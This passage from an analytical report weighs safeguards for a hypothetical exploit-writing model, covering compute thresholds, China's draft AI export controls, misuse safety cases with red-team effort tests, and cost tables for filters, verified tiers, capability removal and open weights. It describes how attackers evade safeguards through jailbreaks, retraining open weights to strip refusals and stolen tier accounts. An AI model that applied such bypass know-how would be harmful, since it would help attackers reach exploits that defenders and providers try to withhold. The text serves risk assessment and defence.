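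Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A threshold low enough to cover 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would also cover student projects and ordinary businesses worldwide, and regulators couldn't tell from computing totals which ones were removing a model's refusals. Chip controls have the same weakness, since the group needs only a few chips and may live in a country that can import them freely. Compute controls can delay a state or company that wants to train its own Finder, but they can't stop people from retraining Finder once its weights are public.

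### What better training does to a fixed threshold

A threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their data ended in 2023, and the plausible range was wide, from 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continued, the computing for a given ability after m months would be:

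computing needed = original computing × 0.5^(m ÷ 8)

An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, or about 3 × 10²⁵ at the slowest rate in the range. Either way, a developer could then reach it while staying well below the threshold. The government could lower the threshold every year, but it would then regulate smaller and smaller developers, many of whose models would pose no particular danger. Falling chip prices cause the opposite problem, because more developers can afford to cross a threshold that once applied only to the leaders.

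Total compute can also understate a model's strength. ChinaTalk explains that many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, which saves compute by using only a small part of a very large model for each token. A compute threshold therefore underestimates the strength of these models.

A government that relied on a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of exploit writing. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had crossed that threshold by October 20, 2026, when GLM-5.3 was already out, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

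### China's draft export ban

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code or helps it avoid detection, if the technology meets certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence if they met specified benchmarks.

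The draft separates attack from defence, as Tencent did when it chose the training data for Hy4. Finder would be hard to classify because its ability to find flaws would probably need a licence, while its exploit writing might fall under the ban, depending on the performance levels and on what officials count as malicious code.

Developers would also need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the global top 10. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the size threshold, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion weights, is far below it and could qualify only through its ranking. The ranking condition makes up for some weaknesses of a compute threshold, but it is vague. The ranking can be based on performance, safety, popularity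 or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

Under the draft, if a Chinese company owned Finder and needed a licence to export its weights, foreigners could still send requests to the model through an API or an app. Installing it on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. The US directive of June barred foreigners even from sending requests. Beijing's approach is far easier to enforce because the provider doesn't need to know each user's nationality, but it relies on the provider's filters to stop misuse by foreign users.

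The draft also leaves considerable room for open-weight models. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the rules wouldn't apply to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people can already download. New open releases that need a licence could get one automatically. ChinaTalk points out that the draft might even speed up some releases, because a company that publishes its weights before the rules take effect avoids the licensing question. The automatic licences would not cover the banned technologies, so a Chinese developer has a reason to remove attack skills from a model before publishing it.

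The commerce ministry's stated reason is that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against important systems, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Safety is probably not the only motive. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and the cyber controls are mainly meant to protect state security. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets.

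The public could comment until November 15, and the ban has not taken effect. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) reported that the government had not yet decided their final scope.

Companies already have to register exports of any technology on the draft list. This requirement took effect on October 16 and includes exports they had begun but not finished. So far it doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese news report relaying a state media account, says DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then completed their open releases and licensed technology abroad.

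## Estimating what a combination of restrictions achieves

A provider that combines several of these measures has to estimate how many attacks would still succeed and how much legitimate work the combination would block. Testing each measure separately isn't enough to estimate either amount. If an expert needs six hours to get past Finder's filter, the provider still has to work out how many people would spend that long and what they could do afterwards.

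### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse, in which the developer argues either that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that it has the capability but its safeguards withstood a red team. They wrote in April 2025 that red teams could measure how hard it is to reach a capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

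A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They count only attempts by novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on the attempt. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains the purpose: a developer can base a decision on a test result only if it knows which result would be good enough.

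The developer begins with the risk that exists without its model. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to work, how likely they are to succeed after that much work, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They then re-estimate the chance of success for novices who have a version of the model that answers every request.

Next, the developer measures how much effort the safeguards add. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the whole project, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester has got the model to answer and how long it took. The testers should be more skilled than the novices and have at least the same resources, including any jailbreaks for sale online. They shouldn't own shares in the company, because finding a serious flaw could then cost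 them money.

Repeated bans would interrupt this test, so the developer tests them separately. The developer tells a tester when he would have lost his account, lets him continue, and adds a penalty to his time. A second red team determines the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check.

The results go into this formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

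The average covers novices who give up early and novices who keep going. Safeguards lower it by using up the novices' time. If a novice spends a month evading safeguards for every month of useful work, after two months he is only as likely to succeed as someone who had the unprotected model for one month.

In this example with invented numbers, novices with the unprotected model have a 1% chance of success after one month, and the safeguards double the time they need:

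| Novices who give up after | Share of novices | Success without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 8 months | 10% | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

With 100 attempts a year, the unprotected model would add 6.8 successes (7.4 − 0.6) and the protected one would add 2.2. If each success did $10 million of damage, the safeguards would cut the added harm from $68 million to $22 million a year. The developer would release the model only if $22 million was below a limit it had set beforehand.

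Most of these inputs are expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model. It assumes, for example, that attempts are independent and that novices ask the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards slow them down. The developer is supposed to choose pessimistic values to make up for such errors. It must also argue that the AI model can't cause comparable harm in some other way, and that the model behaves in tests as it will after release.

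Safeguards can also fail after release, so the red team keeps working and the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices still had months of work to do. A month would be much too long for an attack that takes a few days, a problem the paper leaves open. Finder has this problem because a single answer could contain a complete exploit.

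### What to test for each adversary

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, sets out a more general procedure in five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which adversaries it is considering, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The list should cover safeguards that keep adversaries from accessing the system, safeguards that stop those with access from misusing it, and the work of keeping both effective. AISI recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or at least check it.

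If Finder's provider followed these steps, the adversary it chose would determine most of the tests. Clymer and colleagues' test of effort suits the novice. For a skilled criminal, the provider needs to know how often false identities pass its checks and how many approved accounts thieves take over each year.

A well-funded group can spend far longer on an attack than the provider's testers can. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating for this by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards during the test. The provider should also test what a student model learns from Finder's answers and, if it plans to publish the weights, put Finder through the same worst-case retraining that OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

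To estimate how well its restrictions would hold up against a state, the provider should have professionals try to steal the weights, with help from someone playing a bribed employee. AISI's principles don't cover theft, so a provider could follow them completely and still know nothing about this risk.

### Expected successes

To compare whole designs, the provider can add up the successes it expects at each level of access:

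expected successes = sum over access levels of (malicious users × chance of obtaining the capability × chance of succeeding with it)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Finder has 10 million users in a year, and 100 of them want an exploit for an attack. Anyone who gets an exploit succeeds in the attack.

- No safeguards: 100 × 1 = 100 successes
- A filter that stops 95% of the malicious users: 100 × 0.05 = 5
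- A tier of 5,000 verified users, 1 in 10,000 of them malicious: 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, in addition to successes with the public model
- A public model without the capability, with which 1% still succeed: 100 × 0.01 = 1
- Open weights, if a fifth of the malicious users can retrain the model: 100 × 0.2 = 20
- Open weights, if one altered copy circulates: 100 × 1 = 100

The share of malicious users is ten times as high in the tier as among the public, because the tier attracts people who want exploits. The tier still adds few successes because it is small. Including it, the total is 5.5 successes with the filter and 1.5 with removal.

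The provider also has to count the legitimate work it blocks, which Clymer and colleagues' formula leaves out. Suppose 20,000 security professionals use Finder, and each has 50 tasks a year that require an exploit, for a total of 1 million tasks. The filter can't distinguish their requests from the criminals', so it refuses 95% of them too. The tier admits 5,000 professionals and answers all their requests. If the weights are open, a fifth of the professionals can retrain the model, and all of them can use an altered copy.

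If each refused task costs a professional $100 in extra time, these are the total costs of attacks and refusals:

| Design | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks refused | Cost at $0.5 million per attack | Cost at $10 million | Cost at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 0 | $50 million | $1,000 million | $10,000 million |
| Filter | 5 | 950,000 | $98 million | $145 million | $595 million |
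| Filter and tier | 5.5 | 712,500 | $74 million | $126 million | $621 million |
| Removal | 1 | 1,000,000 | $101 million | $110 million | $200 million |
| Removal and tier | 1.5 | 750,000 | $76 million | $90 million | $225 million |
| Open weights, a fifth can retrain | 20 | 800,000 | $90 million | $280 million | $2,080 million |
| Open weights, altered copy | 100 | 0 | $50 million | $1,000 million | $10,000 million |

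### Which assumptions change the ranking

The best design depends on the damage per attack. At $0.5 million, the refusals cost more than the attacks they prevent. At $10 million, the cheapest design is removal with a verified tier. At $100 million, the provider should drop the tier, because it adds half an attack a year, costing $50 million, and saves professionals only $25 million.

The table doesn't include the cost of making a second model for the tier. Without that cost, removal with a tier is cheaper than a filter with a tier if an attack does more than about $940,000 of damage. If the second model cost another $100 million, that threshold would rise to about $26 million. A removable module might avoid most of this cost if it worked in a leading model.

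Removal also looks good here because the example assumes it nearly always works. That is doubtful for exploits, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81% on Moonshot's own test despite the data filtering. If 81 of the 100 criminals succeeded, removal alone would be far worse than the filter, though the test score doesn't measure how many would succeed.

With open weights, the result depends on whether anyone shares an altered copy. The figure of 20 is right only if everyone who wants an unrestricted model has to make their own. Since people have already published thousands of altered open-weight models, 100 is the safer assumption.

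Shared bypasses have a similar effect on filters. If a jailbreak that anyone could copy worked for one month of the year, and attackers were spread evenly over the year, the filter would let through about 13 attacks instead of 5. If it worked for two months, the filter would let through about 21, slightly more than in the open-weight case without an altered copy. Adding a second filter might not help. Two filters that each stop 95% of attacks would let through only 0.25 if they failed independently, but 5 if the same people got past both.

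Stolen accounts could make the tier the weakest part of the design. At a theft rate of 0.5% a year, thieves would steal 25 of the 5,000 accounts. If each one led to a successful attack, the number of successful attacks under removal with a tier would rise from 1.5 to 26.5. The tier would then be worth having only if an attack did less than about $1 million of damage, down from $50 million.

Any restriction on Finder achieves less if an equally capable open-weight model is available. If 80 of the 100 attackers could use such a model, Finder's filter would prevent 19 attacks instead of 95, and each prevented attack would cost $5 million in refused work instead of $1 million. The professionals could also switch to the open model, which would lower the cost of refusals. A provider should therefore redo the calculation whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. Open-weight models lag by 4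 to 7 months in cyber, so this could be several times a year.

The estimate that a refusal costs $100 may be far too low, because some refused tasks would have led to repairs. If one refusal in 100,000 left open a flaw that somebody later used in an attack, refusals under the filter-and-tier design would lead to about 7 attacks, more than the 5.5 that the design fails to stop.

The estimate also depends on how likely each group is to use an exploit successfully. Suppose ordinary malicious users succeed only a tenth of the time, while the more skilled ones who get into the tier always succeed. Users who get past the filter then carry out 0.5 successful attacks and those in the tier carry out another 0.5, so stricter vetting deserves as much attention as a better filter.

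### How uncertain the inputs are

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, made a similar calculation for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divided this among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many attempts the model would add and how often those would succeed. They then multiplied the added harm by a factor for each way of releasing the model:

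| Release | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $68 billion |
| API with filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can set up front companies. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level with a public API. In the Finder example, the filter leaves 5% of that exposure, which misses the target, while removal combined with a tier just about meets it.

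These results are even less certain than they look. The factors are the researchers' assumptions, and the 90% interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For serious intrusions into company networks, the calculation uses a 60% success rate from a simulated network, but multiplying estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gives 8.4%. The calculation also leaves out the model's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a firm claim only about the public API, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of estimates of cybercrime's cost.

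They assume that filters leave about half of the harm, while the Finder example assumes 5%. With a factor of 0.55, Finder's filter would let through 55 attacks instead of 5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well filters work, and nobody has published measurements of that.

A provider can handle this uncertainty better by using ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts how uncertain they are about each input, then repeatedly drawing random values from the resulting ranges to get a distribution of total risk. For example, if Finder's filter stops between 80% and 99% of malicious users, the provider should expect 1 to 20 successes and check whether its preferred design is still best at both ends of that range.

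The estimate should also allow for changes in the attacks themselves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three effects of a model: attacks succeed more often, attackers launch more of them, and they can take on larger and better-defended victims. The Finder example assumes a fixed number of attackers and a fixed amount of damage from each. If an agent let every attacker hit ten companies instead of one, the expected harm would be ten times as high, even with no more people getting past the safeguards.

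### Comparing the measures

The table covers each measure used alone. "Strong" evidence can be evidence that a measure fails.

| Measure | Adversaries it can stop | Cost to legitimate users | What the provider can revoke or change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Novices without a working jailbreak | Refusals of dual-use work | The hosted model | Strong that it isn't enough alone |
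| Deployment filters | Most novices; they delay skilled attackers | Over-refusals, especially in security and virology | The filter, for everyone at once | Fairly strong; thousands of hours of attacks, mostly in developers' own tests |
| Verified tiers | Novices, and criminals who can't pass the checks | Applications, less privacy, exclusion of some honest users | One person's access | Weak; little public data on wrong approvals or stolen accounts |
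| Data filtering | Novices; it slows groups that lack suitable data | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | Nothing in copies already released | Moderate for biology in small models; weak for exploits |
| Unlearning | Some inference-only users | Usually a small loss of general ability | Nothing in copies already released | Strong that retraining can undo it |
| Removable modules | Inference-only users, and thieves who don't get the module | A small loss of general ability | One customer's access to a module | Early; models of up to 5 billion weights |
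| Secret keys in open weights | Downloaders without the key | Little for users; extra training for the developer | Nothing after a key leaks | Weak; small models and no proof of security |
| Limits on hosted fine-tuning | Customers who would train away refusals | Less choice, and the provider sees the data | The tuned copy | Moderate; mostly experiments on small models |
| Defences against distillation | Groups that copy answers on a large scale | Some blocked requests and extra charges | Accounts, but not answers already copied | Weak to moderate; mostly developers' own figures |
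| Withholding the weights | Everyone who can't steal them or train an equal model | No private use, and less outside research | Access to the hosted model, but not stolen copies | Strong that it preserves control; weak on resistance to states |
| Tamper-resistant weights | Novices at most, until someone shares an altered copy | Possible loss of related skills | Nothing | Strong that current methods fail |
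| Chip and compute controls | Developers who need very large training runs | Licences, delays and higher costs | Governments can change the rules, but not recall trained models | Mixed for large runs; strong that cheap fine-tuning escapes |
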